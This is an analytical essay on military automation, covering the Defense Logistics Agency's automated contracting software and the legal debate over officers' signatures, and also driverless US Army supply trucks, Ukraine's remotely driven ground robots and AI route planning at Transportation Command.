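A contracting officer has to sign contracts for the US government. The officers in PACE agreed once to let the program use their signatures, and after that they received no notice before or after it put their names on an order. The auditors concluded that this broke two federal laws and the government's purchasing regulations. They doubted whether DLA had properly formed any of the 333,304 contracts.

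The auditors based their case on the legal requirements for a signature. Under a 1998 law on government paperwork, an electronic signature must identify a particular person and show that this person approves the information in the document. Under a 2000 law on electronic commerce, a person must adopt the signature "with the intent to sign the record." The auditors reasoned that officers cannot approve or intend to sign an order they have never seen, and that knowing in general how PACE works does not amount to approving a specific contract. The regulations also require the contracting officer to ensure that each contract meets all legal requirements before the government enters into it, which an officer cannot do for an order they don't know exists.

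DLA's lawyers replied that the whole purpose of such a system was to avoid human intervention in each purchase, so it was "irrelevant" whether officers knew of every order. They relied on another part of the 2000 law, which permits "electronic agents," programs that can act "without review or action by an individual" at the time. On this view, a contracting officer using PACE is roughly like an investor who has told a broker to buy shares below a certain price. The officer has to know the rules in the software and agree to be bound by what it does under them, but doesn't have to approve each order. The Pentagon's director of procurement policy and its General Counsel's office both supported DLA.

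The auditors answered that the law accepts an electronic agent only if its actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Here that person is a federal agency, which only a contracting officer can bind. The auditors therefore still wanted an officer to know about and approve the specific contract.

DLA seems to have the better argument about electronic agents. If the law defines them as programs that may act without anyone's review, it can hardly require a review each time one acts. The auditors' argument about responsibility is stronger. An investor can ask a human broker to explain a bad purchase, and can sue. PACE cannot be held responsible, so responsibility falls back on an officer who had never heard of the order.

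DLA refused to stop. In November 2011, during the audit, it had issued a policy requiring officers to designate PACE as their electronic agent and consent to its use of their signatures. The auditors considered this the old practice under a new description. They published their report in June 2012 with the recommendation still open and asked DLA to reconsider by July 5. It is unclear whether the auditors ever formally dropped the recommendation, but DLA has continued to make automated awards.

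The software took over the labor, the decision and the approval, while a named official remained legally responsible. That official has consented in advance to a very large number of purchases, and this consent is meaningful only to the extent that the official understands the program's rules.

Figures from PACE's successor suggest that requiring an officer to click to approve every order would have changed little. *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades* (Perry, 2025) reports that a team of 30 ran the successor program as it made about 151,311 awards, worth $1.086 billion, in the year to May 2024. Divided equally, that is about 20 awards per person every working day. DLA estimates that handling them manually would have taken more than 400 additional contracting specialists, which implies that each would complete only one or two a day. A team member approving 20 a day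 between other duties would have only minutes for each. The officers might have provided the signatures auditors wanted, but they would still have known little about the orders they were approving.

### Checks after the award

DLA responded to the auditors by deciding to inspect the system and a sample of its results instead of each order. From 2011, its buying centers had to include a representative sample of automated awards in their monthly price reviews. DLA also created a twice-yearly review of the software, to begin in April 2012. Reviewers were to check whether the software's results met the same legal requirements as manual awards, whether its price limits still suited the market, and whether officers had completed their training and signed their consent.

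The auditors asked that the samples also include cases PACE had passed to a buyer, and that contracting officers not review awards they were responsible for.

The program is still in place. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Automated Procurement Systems Internal Controls (APSIC) Program* (2024) covers the software's results, its pricing logic, the logic for judging whether a vendor is fit to receive a contract, officers' training and documentation, price trends, and after-the-fact reviews of award files. The same provision appears in the agency's *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive (DLAD)* (2026), which contains its purchasing rules as of January 2026. A separate manual contains the procedures.

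These reviews provide real but limited human oversight, since people can find and correct a bad setting. Reviewers cannot stop a particular order, because they see it only after the vendor has it. The reviews also do not put a human on the loop. At the 2023–24 rate, PACE's successor makes about 75,000 awards in six months, so a flaw that reviewers missed in the monthly price samples could affect many orders before the next software review.

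Relying on sample checks after orders are placed may be an acceptable risk for spare parts such as gaskets. Most automated orders are small, and DLA can often recover from a bad one by returning the goods or buying again. Such checks would work much less well for decisions the government cannot reverse.

Fraud is a harder test of this approach, because a dishonest vendor tries to look normal. The rules for winning an automated award are public. By submitting a quote, a vendor promises, among other things, that it uses no prohibited telecommunications equipment. The software cannot inspect the part itself, but it can check some claims against government records. Evans said, for example, that it confirms whether a vendor who needs access to sensitive information has had a cybersecurity assessment.

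DLA does watch for one suspicious pattern. If a firm registered on the bidding website within the past 60 days and submits far more quotes than new firms usually do, DLA excludes those quotes from both automated and manual awards. The agency doesn't explain the rule, but the rule would block someone who set up a company, underbid everyone on hundreds of parts and disappeared. A fraudster could get around it by waiting two months before bidding. A human buyer might be suspicious of an unknown company with an oddly low price, although a buyer with hundreds of orders to place might not be.

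### Why the most urgent orders went to people

The military ranks its supply requests from 01, the most urgent, to 15. DLA excluded from PACE all priority 01 requests for items it did not stock, along with some aviation requests at priorities 02 and 03. Emergency buyers handled these requests manually.

DLA gave its most urgent orders to human buyers because of their urgency. If the race argument applied neatly to purchasing, DLA would have automated those orders first. It is unclear whether the emergency buyers were faster than PACE, because the auditors did not report how long the buyers took.

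The auditors timed 15,462 requests at priorities 02 and 03 that went through PACE. On average, the award came 23 days after the request and delivery came 76 days after it. They thought this was slow enough to affect combat units. One unit waited 84 days for DLA to award a $1,389 contract for 40 medical headlamps, which the vendor then delivered in 10 days. DLA replied that there were legitimate reasons for the apparent delays in the auditors' examples.

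The averages are also an imperfect measure of the software's speed. The auditors put these requests at less than 3% of all PACE awards, which is possible only if the total includes awards that buyers completed. The 15,462 requests may therefore also include some that buyers completed.

Computing took up very little of the 23 days. A normal solicitation stayed open for 14 days so that vendors could respond, and a person running the same competition would also have had to wait. An emergency buyer's advantage was probably being able to skip this wait, at the risk of fewer quotes and a worse price. Software can skip it too, because the 2026 rules allow DLA to award a contract before the closing date if it has documented that the item is urgent.

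Most of the delay came after the award. If PACE had issued all of these orders instantly, the average unit would still have waited 53 days for the vendor to deliver. The award accounted for almost all of the delay for the headlamps, but for the typical order, removing a buyer could eliminate only a modest part of the wait.

The auditors suggested that DLA consider sending more of its urgent requests to its emergency buyers. DLA had not done so because it was unsure it had enough of these buyers. The staff shortage that led DLA to build PACE also kept fairly urgent orders in the system.

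### From fixed rules to AI agents

Automated buying has grown since the audit. In the three years the auditors studied, PACE made an average of about 111,000 awards a year without human action. Its successor made 151,311 in 2023–24, more than a third above that average, and spent about twice as much a year, not adjusted for inflation.

One purpose of PACE was to free staff to work on long-term contracts, but automation has spread to some of that work too. According to Perry, DLA's software now sets up small long-term contracts and made 4,312 of them that year.

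DLA's automated orders far outnumber Perry's figures because the agency places most of them under existing long-term contracts, which leave the software little to decide. Adarryl Roberts, the agency's chief information officer, cited "about 10,000 automated contract orders per day" in Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025).

Roberts said the next step was to keep orders moving "without having to kick out for a human to go and fix it." The cases that now go to a human include odd prices, quotes with remarks, and vendors who object to a term. Fixed rules handle these cases badly, and a buyer's judgment still matters most in them. If DLA automates them too, buyers' role in purchasing will shrink by more than the number of orders suggests.

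Simple software robots will not be enough to automate purchasing at the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA). The agency has used these "bots" for years to copy data between systems and do other repetitive tasks. ExecutiveGov's *DLA Uses Bots to Automate Processes, Plans to Boost Bot Development* reports that, under an earlier chief information officer, DLA had more than 120 bots and was building about 40 a year. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes a team in Richmond and Columbus whose bots notify suppliers, fetch proof of delivery and clean up records after an award. These bots saved about 18,000 hours, roughly what nine people work in a year. Before building a bot, the team interviews the staff who do the job and maps each step. Team member Marcus Miller said that a process must be well defined and consistently followed before anyone can automate it.

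AI agents loosen that condition. An agent can read a vendor's remark, work out that it concerns a different kind of box, check whether the box is acceptable and carry on, all without a rule about boxes. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September that nearly 200 bots based on such agents were already running autonomously at DLA. That number does not measure how much authority the bots have, because an agent that chases late paperwork without supervision counts as autonomous but matters far less than one that can pick a vendor.

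If DLA let AI agents make awards, its legal argument from 2012 would be harder to sustain. DLA had argued that an officer need not know about each order because the officer knows the rules the program will follow. That was plausible for PACE, which compared prices by a formula. No officer can know in advance how an AI agent will weigh an odd remark against a low price, even after training in how the system works. The 2000 law defines an electronic agent broadly enough to include AI, but an officer's advance consent would mean less because they would be agreeing to the agent's future judgment as well as to a set of rules.

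DLA could limit the problem by letting an agent prepare a case and leaving the award to a formula or a buyer. In 2025, Roberts said that DLA had concentrated on "deterministic models," which always give the same output for the same input, because the agency could be highly confident in their results. An officer could still give fairly meaningful consent to such a model's rules.

He also said in February that AI systems were not yet completely trustworthy and that AI should be a decision enabler, not a decision maker (Mahoney 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). Taken literally, this would keep AI agents from making awards. But DLA's older software, which uses a price formula, has been choosing vendors since 2004. If the agency means to keep people in charge of decisions, it is odd to apply that principle only to AI. The better reason for treating the two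 differently is that people can predict what the formula will do.

"Not yet" may also be the important part of what Roberts said. If people are involved because AI is unreliable, their role will shrink as AI improves. A requirement that a person answer for each award would keep people involved for longer, but DLA argued against one in 2012 and, in practice, prevailed.

### Staff shortages, China and Russia

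At the same event in 2025, Roberts said that DLA had to move quickly to "keep up with our adversaries in China and Russia." This is the race argument applied to supply. He was talking about giving AI and automation to the people who do the work, and he did not claim that either country buys spare parts faster than the United States.

It is hard to know how much Roberts's remark about China reveals about DLA's motives. Roberts also called the COVID-19 pandemic a turning point in the agency's use of new technology, and linked DLA's plans to the Trump administration's AI action plan. Officials who want support for a project have good reason to mention China whether or not it motivates them. Evans, who works on the purchasing systems, said in 2024 that DLA was automating to buy things faster. The agency judges its contracting staff partly on how quickly they make awards.

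Major General Stephanie Howard runs a DLA center that opened in July 2026 to speed up the use of AI and is due to close after 18 months. In August, she warned that DLA "could become irrelevant" if it ignores the technology (Goulait 2026, *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations*). No other agency stands ready to take over DLA's work, but managers can worry about being left behind even without a direct competitor. That worry could push an agency to automate even if relations with China and Russia were excellent.

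Rivalry may still help DLA get money for AI, or make its leaders accept risks they would otherwise avoid. But the agency had let software place orders without human approval more than 20 years before Roberts made his remark, and its reason for doing so still applies. Any government that has trouble hiring specialists would like to avoid needing 400 of them.

DLA's leaders deny that they want to cut jobs. Howard expects agents to free employees for more complex problems, and she calls employees' fear the main obstacle. Her deputy, Sean De Lorenzo, says that AI is never intended to replace staff. The figure of 400 suggests how both the promise and the fear could be justified. An agency can keep all its current staff and still have far fewer people for each order it places, because it never hires those it would once have needed.

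Competition with China and Russia also gives DLA a reason to keep some of those people. Roberts warned in February 2026 that adversaries could disable AI-driven systems by attacking the connections they depend on. If an attack disabled the purchasing software, the team of 30 could place only about 7% of its usual one-time orders, because DLA estimates that doing the work by hand would take more than 400 additional specialists. Buyers elsewhere in the agency could take on some of the rest, but they already have their own orders.

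## Supply transport: US Army trucks and Ukraine's ground robots

Soldiers who drive ammunition to the front may die on the way, so armed forces have a reason to automate driving that they lack for purchasing, which DLA's buyers do in offices far from any enemy. The US Army has worked on driverless supply trucks since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but its latest design has not yet reached ordinary units. Ukraine's government paid for its first ground robots, which are vehicles with nobody aboard that a remote operator usually drives, in November 2024. By October 2026, its forces were running more than 31,000 robot missions a month.

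### The US Army's driverless trucks

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan pushed the Army to look for ways to move supplies with fewer people on the road. It began a trial called Expedient Leader Follower in 2017, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers drive the first truck and driverless trucks follow it. A bomb can still kill the crew in front, but the trucks behind carry only cargo. The Army fitted driving kits from Robotic Research to the Palletized Load System, a heavy truck made by Oshkosh. By 2021, one transportation company had received 60 of these systems for testing.

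In 2023, the Army closed the program and began converting the robotic trucks back to manual driving. It still wanted driverless trucks but now preferred to buy a system industry had already developed. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a competition for one. American troops had left Afghanistan two years earlier, so starting over put few drivers in danger.

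The replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S), and its schedule has moved several times:

- In December 2023, the Army announced awards worth $14.8 million to three firms for four prototypes each, as Higgins reported in *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* (2023).
- In February 2025, with two firms left, Major General Michelle Donahue hoped to field the trucks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2026 at the latest. She warned in Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025) that it could take 24 months, because Congress had not passed a defense budget.
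- In May 2026, the US Army's *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026), a notice to contractors, announced that the service intended to award a ten-year production contract.
- The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* gives mid-fiscal 2027, roughly the spring of 2027, as the target for putting prototypes in a unit. Before the choice, the Army had been aiming for early fiscal 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*.

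Janes, a defense publisher, also reported in 2025 that stopgap funding was holding the trucks back. These delays happened because the Army changed how it wanted to buy the trucks and Congress was late with the money, not because of a judgment that supply trucks need drivers. Officials may well believe that they are in a race with China, but Congress still did not pass a budget on time.

The US Army has a history of restarting its robotics efforts. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) notes that two earlier Army programs, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled over cost or survivability. The Army has now set up an office called Mission Autonomy, whose three priorities include logistics. At its launch in Detroit, someone with years of experience in Army robotics asked whether this was just another reset.

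Even if ATV-S arrives on time, people will still do much of the work. The May 2026 notice lists three ways the trucks can drive: following one another in a convoy, following a route planned in advance, or being steered by a soldier by remote control. People will still decide where the trucks go and drive the remote-controlled ones.

Donahue expected the system to let truck companies move 50% more over a sustained period. A gain is plausible because the trucks could keep moving without stopping for drivers to sleep, but the 50% figure was a forecast from the general in charge of Army sustainment. This motive is closer to the race argument than the threat of roadside bombs was, because it concerns how much an army can move in a given time.

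The Army's other experiments have more ordinary motives, like those of a large company with a fleet of vans. Officials began testing commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning in November 2026, Nieberg reported in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (2026). Five firms are competing for up to $30 million in prizes. The Pentagon owns more than 150,000 cars, vans and trucks for routine transport, and it wants to spend less on moving people and goods and to free the soldiers who drive them. For the first few weeks, human drivers are taking the test vehicles around the base to build the maps the software needs.

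A flat road on a mapped base is about the easiest place for a military vehicle to drive itself. The Army also plans to use Camp Ripley, Minnesota, to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic (Peck, 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*).

### Robot deliveries in Ukraine

Ukraine had much less time. Russia now flies so many small attack drones near the front that ordinary vehicles can no longer deliver supplies there (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Both sides destroy vehicles of any kind in this "kill zone," which is 5 to 30 miles deep according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Becomes World Leader in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*.

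Supplies reach the front in stages. Large trucks bring them to distribution points in the rear, where soldiers move the loads to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally carry them on foot. The loads get smaller at each transfer, and Russian reconnaissance can notice the activity. Robots have taken over the last part, from the farthest point that ordinary vehicles can reach at tolerable risk to the positions, while people still drive the trucks in the rear.

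Ukraine's Defense Ministry publishes a monthly count of logistics and evacuation missions. These are the figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), with the growth rates worked out from them:

| Month, 2026 | Missions | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | |
| February | 7,960 | +6% |
| March | 9,072 | +14% |
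| April | 11,028 | +22% |
| May | 14,059 | +27% |
| June | 16,663 | +19% |
| July | 19,935 | +20% |
| August | 25,136 | +26% |
| September | 28,491 | +13% |
| October | 31,398 | +10% |

The ministry first reported 25,143 missions for August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and later corrected the figure slightly. October's total works out to about one mission every 85 seconds.

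Much of the early growth came from more units using robots. Bidochko reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. Missions per unit therefore stayed about the same, at 64 in January and 61 in May, or roughly two a day. Once nearly every brigade has robots, further growth will have to come from each brigade using them more. This may be one reason growth slowed in the fall, and mud may be another.

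The count also has some weaknesses as a measure of supply. It covers missions rather than tons. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment in an online store run by Brave1, the government's defense technology program. This gives them a reason to record trips they might once have left out, and perhaps to split one load between two trips. Brave1 staff verify each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield management software. That should catch invented missions, but it would not rule out split loads, because both trips would be real.

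Bidochko reports that ground robots in the 3rd Assault Brigade carried 30 tons in January 2025 and were carrying 300 tons a month a year later. If a soldier on foot can carry 25 kilograms of supplies, moving 300 tons would take 12,000 trips through the kill zone. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026) reports that the National Guard had moved nearly 6,200 metric tons and evacuated 499 soldiers, some of them dead, but this total combines ground robots with aerial drones.

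A few units now depend on robots for most of their deliveries. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90%. The usual figure for the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, is about 80%. Battalion commander Andrii Kupriianov gave that estimate to the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske in November, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026).

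Small Wars Journal gives the same figure for Ukraine's entire front line and adds that the Defense Ministry wants to reach 100%. The national figure is harder to believe than the one for the corps, which is among the best-equipped formations in the army. Checking the national figure would require counting every delivery to the front, including those soldiers make on foot.

These shares can also fall. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones*, a commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade said that ground robots handled up to 80% of the brigade's logistics one summer but only about 50% after the weather worsened and drones ran short. The brigade also delivers with heavy aerial drones, so soldiers did not necessarily carry the rest.

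### What people still do

Ukraine has moved drivers out of the vehicles, but they still drive them remotely. Bidochko writes that each additional drone generally requires another operator. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most systems that people call autonomous follow set paths or steer around simple obstacles, while the operator makes the important decisions.

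In the terms of the spare-part example, robots have taken over the carrying and its danger. People still make the decisions, give the approvals and bear the legal responsibility. An operator who steers a robot the whole way has closer control than a buyer who approves an order, because the robot stops if the operator does nothing.

Supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometers through the kill zone, and robots typically travel at up to 15 kilometers an hour. Even at top speed, a round trip takes an operator two to nearly three hours. An operator therefore delivers far less in a shift than a truck driver could on a safe road, but the robot still saves a great deal of work compared with soldiers carrying packs along the same route.

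The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series* warns that using more robots requires training more operators, technicians and planners, and supplying batteries, generators, spare parts and support vehicles. Bidochko's figure of about one operator per drone leaves out the technicians and planners, so the total number of people per robot must be higher, although some technicians and planners can serve several robots.

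Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes a ground robot crew in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade that is short of batteries and spends hours charging them while delivery requests pile up. If a robot gets stuck in mud or its battery dies, soldiers walk several kilometers under the threat of drone attack to recover it. These recoveries expose the people who maintain the system to some of the danger the robot was supposed to remove.

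The variety of robots adds to the work. In *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*, Griessel (2026) counts about 550 models from 270 Ukrainian manufacturers. Ivan Halenko, a Ukrainian officer, complained that the robots have "different nuts and bolts, different motors, different power connectors." But Bidochko writes that common standards let more than 200 manufacturers supply what increasingly works as a single fleet. Both could be right if the robots share software and data formats, which would let a commander see them all on one screen, but don't share spare parts such as motors.

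Driving ground robots is also harder than it looks. Olexiy Severin, whose company makes a heavy ground robot, says operators have no equivalent of the simulators that aerial drone pilots practice on. The Euromaidan Press article that quotes him, *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*, also reports that some operators used the same supply route for half a year, giving Russian drone pilots plenty of time to learn it.

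Soldiers may also have to rebuild their positions. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation says in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* that trenches will need to be wider, smoother and better covered so that robots can get through.

### How many robots are lost

Mines, attack drones, gunfire and rough terrain often destroy the robots. Maksym Vasylchenko, who runs the robot maker Tencore, said in late 2025 that one brigade reported losing two to five a day. Kyiv Post reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's basic model costs around $22,000 and that donations paid for about half of that unit's robots. At that price, the brigade Vasylchenko described would have been losing $44,000 to $110,000 worth of robots a day.

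Replacing such losses requires a large and fast supply of new machines. Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026 and wants manufacturers to produce 50,000 by the end of the year. The Defense Ministry counted about 171,000 missions from January to October, or about seven for each of the 25,000 robots. This is only a rough guide to how long a robot lasts, because some robots arrived late, some are still working, and older ones made part of the trips. It does suggest that the army treats robots as more expendable than trucks.

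Armor would make each robot last longer, but it adds weight, heat and cost. Ukraine has mostly chosen light robots that it can replace quickly, a choice it could hardly make for vehicles with drivers.

### Lives, labor or speed?

In March 2026, commanders sent a ground robot to a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot traveled about 12 kilometers each way and took 12 hours. A drone hit it and the operator briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

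The robot averaged two kilometers an hour, less than half of normal walking pace, but the alternatives were to send a stretcher team through the minefield or to leave the man where he was.

In another, even slower rescue, a soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed the first six robots sent to him, and the seventh brought him back on a 64-kilometer mission. If the robots cost about $22,000 each, the six losses came to roughly $130,000. The repeated attempts are better explained by a wish to protect rescuers than by a wish to save time.

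Ukrainian officials give the same reason. The Defense Ministry describes ground robots as technology that minimizes the risk to people at the front. In 2024, the General Staff used a model to estimate that using them systematically could reduce personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. That forecast is hard to check now because Russian drones have changed the front so much since then.

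Ukraine is also short of soldiers. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report in which Ukrainian commanders said that combining aerial drones with ground robots could help with the shortage. Robots can help even if each one needs an operator, because a soldier who drives one from a shelter is much less likely to be killed or wounded than one who walks through the kill zone. Armies can also recruit operators from a wider group. One operator in the 33rd Brigade is 54, an age at which few people could carry heavy loads to the front on foot.

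Officials disagree about how far robots should replace soldiers. Volodymyr Rovensky, an officer who works on ground robots for the Ukrainian army, has spoken of the need for robots that can "replace the infantry." According to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, the goal of Ukraine's emerging concept is not to replace soldiers. Mukhina's *Robots won't replace armored vehicles, says Ukrainian company that builds both* (2026) reports the company's view that the two complement each other. Ukraine has an 80% shortage of armored vehicles for evacuating the wounded, so robots may be making up for a lack of vehicles as well as people.

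Ukraine moved supply drivers away from the front because Russian drones were killing them, whereas the race argument says that states remove humans for being too slow. Ukraine would have had this reason even if Russia had never built a ground robot, and Russia is behind. Bidochko counts at least 32 documented Russian models but finds nothing close to Ukraine's volume of missions. In the game between two states, Ukraine's gain from removing drivers is mostly the lives it saves, which it gets whatever Russia does with its own drivers.

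Rivalry still matters here, but in a different way. Russia's attack drones made the roads deadly, and Ukraine responded by automating supply to take people off them. An enemy could put this kind of pressure on any army, even one with plenty of soldiers and no hurry to automate. Bidochko urges the smaller NATO states on Russia's border to plan for robotic resupply now, because they have few people to lose.

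Armies can also return supply work to people. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, by Vivdych (2026), reports Ukraine's claim that it hit more than 4,000 of the robots that year and that the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs again. The figure is uncertain. The Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 is only 3,213, so the two counts must use different rules, and Ukraine has an obvious interest in a high one. But the reported return to troops and armored vehicles is believable, because an army that runs out of robots still has to feed its soldiers, and people can quickly go back to carrying food.

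### Jamming and the case for autonomy

Remote driving requires a connection, which the enemy can attack. Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of two to five kilometers, far shorter than today's supply routes. Crews now switch among radio, fiber-optic cable, relay drones and Starlink satellite internet. If the video cuts out, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an open road.

Since mid-2026, Russia has used dedicated systems to jam the frequencies that Ukrainian Starlink terminals rely on. These systems target drones flying far behind the front, but they also affect any ground robot that uses Starlink. Even without jamming, Starlink often has too little capacity for continuous video from armed ground robots.

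Developers therefore want robots that can navigate without GPS, recognize hazards, and either continue or turn back when they lose contact. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute also lists automatic switching between communication channels, routing, loading and unloading. These features would also let one person look after several robots.

This gives armies a stronger reason to reduce human control than the slowness of drivers does. A faster operator wouldn't help when the connection fails, because the robot either stops, and a drone probably destroys it, or carries on by itself. If Russia gets better at jamming, Ukraine will want more autonomous robots, even if its commanders would prefer to keep a person at the controls.

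A supply robot's autonomy can be fairly modest, however. A robot that retraces its route when it loses contact makes no important decision, and the worst likely outcome is that a position gets its water late. A robot that continues forward could drive into a minefield or deliver ammunition to a trench that the enemy has just taken. Commanders can allow robots to turn back but forbid them to continue, or decide for each mission. This gives commanders some control, but they have to use it before the robot leaves.

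Human oversight is more likely to weaken when one operator supervises several robots. An operator with one robot watches the road the whole way, while an operator with eight will mostly watch a map and respond to alarms, which is the human-on-the-loop arrangement. If a jammer stops all eight at once, the operator faces the kind of overload Hill and Gerras described and will be tempted to let the robots resolve the problem themselves.

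Planners may lose work to software before drivers do. Delta already contains the missions, and scheduling them means matching requests, batteries, robots and routes. Current AI agents can do this desk work, but getting a loaded vehicle out of a shell crater remains difficult for software. A brigade might then have people driving the robots while software decides where they go and in what order. People would still do the tiring work but make fewer of the decisions.

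### Uncrewed supply boats

American forces in the Pacific would have to move supplies across water. The Army is using AI and robot boats for logistics there (Hlad, *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics*, 2026), and Marines have held resupply drills with an uncrewed boat. *Contested Logistics and the “Last Unmanned Mile”* (Garvey, Lwin and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to supply scattered forces that are under fire and lack stable communications. It assumes that the US military cannot count on safe access to its depots and supply lines in a Pacific war. The three guests all work for defense companies, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but that assumption is hard to dispute.

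The motive resembles Ukraine's, since an uncrewed boat can cross dangerous water without risking sailors, but conditions are less favorable. Ukraine's robots repeat the same short routes, with workshops close by. Bidochko points out that an expeditionary force has to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications. Soldiers can walk out and fetch a ground robot that breaks down near Pokrovsk. If an uncrewed boat loses its engine far from port, nobody is aboard to fix it, and the cargo is lost unless another vessel retrieves the boat.

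### AI route planning and false information

US Transportation Command moves troops and supplies around the world for the American armed forces. Its head, General Randall Reed, argued in September 2026 that military supply has become so efficient that it is vulnerable, because adversaries can use AI to find patterns in its regular routes and precise deliveries. Reed wants to use AI to randomize routes, predict problems and send supplies forward before units ask for them (Lawrence, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026).

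Choosing routes at random can reduce convoy losses. Suppose a convoy can take a four-hour road or a six-hour road, and the enemy can ambush only one of them. If planners always choose the faster road, the enemy waits there and catches every convoy. If they toss a coin, the enemy catches half on average, and the average trip takes five hours instead of four. If they use the fast road more often than the slow one, the enemy can wait there and catch more than half. An even split is therefore best as long as an ambush is worse than a two-hour delay.

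Here, a clever enemy is a reason to make supply slower, contrary to the race argument. Even so, Reed wants AI partly because adversaries have it, which is a more direct argument from rivalry than most officials make for automating supply.

Planners don't need software to choose randomly between two roads. But Transportation Command has to spread a great many shipments over ships, aircraft, ports and roads, and a random choice for one shipment can block another. Software can help work out which combinations are possible. Reed also expects it to reduce the mental load on staff, which suggests he sees it as an aid to planners, at least for now.

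Reed warned in the same speech that enemies could manipulate the algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence." Goldfarb and Lindsay had expected adversaries to try this. Reed also said the command has yet to solve the problems of scarce data and flawed synthetic data, which is artificial data used for training.

Randomizing does not protect against this kind of deception, because an enemy who cannot predict the coin toss can still try to change the options. A false report that a bridge is down would remove one of the two roads, and the software would send every convoy down the other. Each choice would be correct given the software's information. With dozens of routes, an enemy would need more false reports, but it could use AI to produce them.

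Human dispatchers could have trouble noticing a problem with a route. Someone who has sent convoys down the same road for months will question a sudden detour through the mountains. If a system randomizes routes, though, strange detours happen every day and no longer serve as a warning. Requiring a person to approve each route would then add little protection, because they would have no good reason to refuse any particular one.

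People could do more by checking the information before the software uses it. A dispatcher could telephone a unit near the bridge, or ask for a photograph, before anyone removes the road from the list. The software could also raise an alarm when the number of open routes drops suddenly. Transportation Command would have to accept some delay for these checks. Reed expects "constant ambush and communications degradation" in a future war. A dispatcher would most need to call the unit under those conditions, but might not get through.

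## Drone factories in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine and Russia have been trying to outproduce each other since 2022, and when either runs short of weapons, people die within weeks. If rivalry makes states take people out of arms plants, the effect should be visible in these two countries. So far, both have expanded production mainly by hiring workers, and have automated later and on a much smaller scale.

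### How many drones they make

Most Ukrainian drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The table's totals up to 2025 are estimates from *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry* (Savchii and Schönborn, 2026), a report by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research center. The FPV figures for 2022 and 2025 come from Just Security, an American law and policy journal. The 2026 total is a claim President Volodymyr Zelensky made in July, reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). The 2026 FPV figure comes from RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, published in November.

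| Year | All Ukrainian drones | FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,000 | 3,000–5,000 |
| 2023 | 600,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | |
| 2025 | 4 million | about 3 million |
| 2026 | 10 million a year (official claim) | 8–9 million |

The early numbers are rough, since the 2022 estimate for FPV drones is higher than the estimate for all drones. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, also gives 2.2 million for 2024, but Savchii and Schönborn list OSW among their sources, so the two figures are probably the same estimate. OSW expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. In January, Ukraine's target for 2026 was 7 million, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Zelensky now wants 20 million a year.

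In October 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry said that drone deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times their level in the same period of 2025. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes this in its headline as a 370% jump in production, but 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270%. Deliveries to the ministry also don't measure total production, because volunteers and individual brigades buy drones too.

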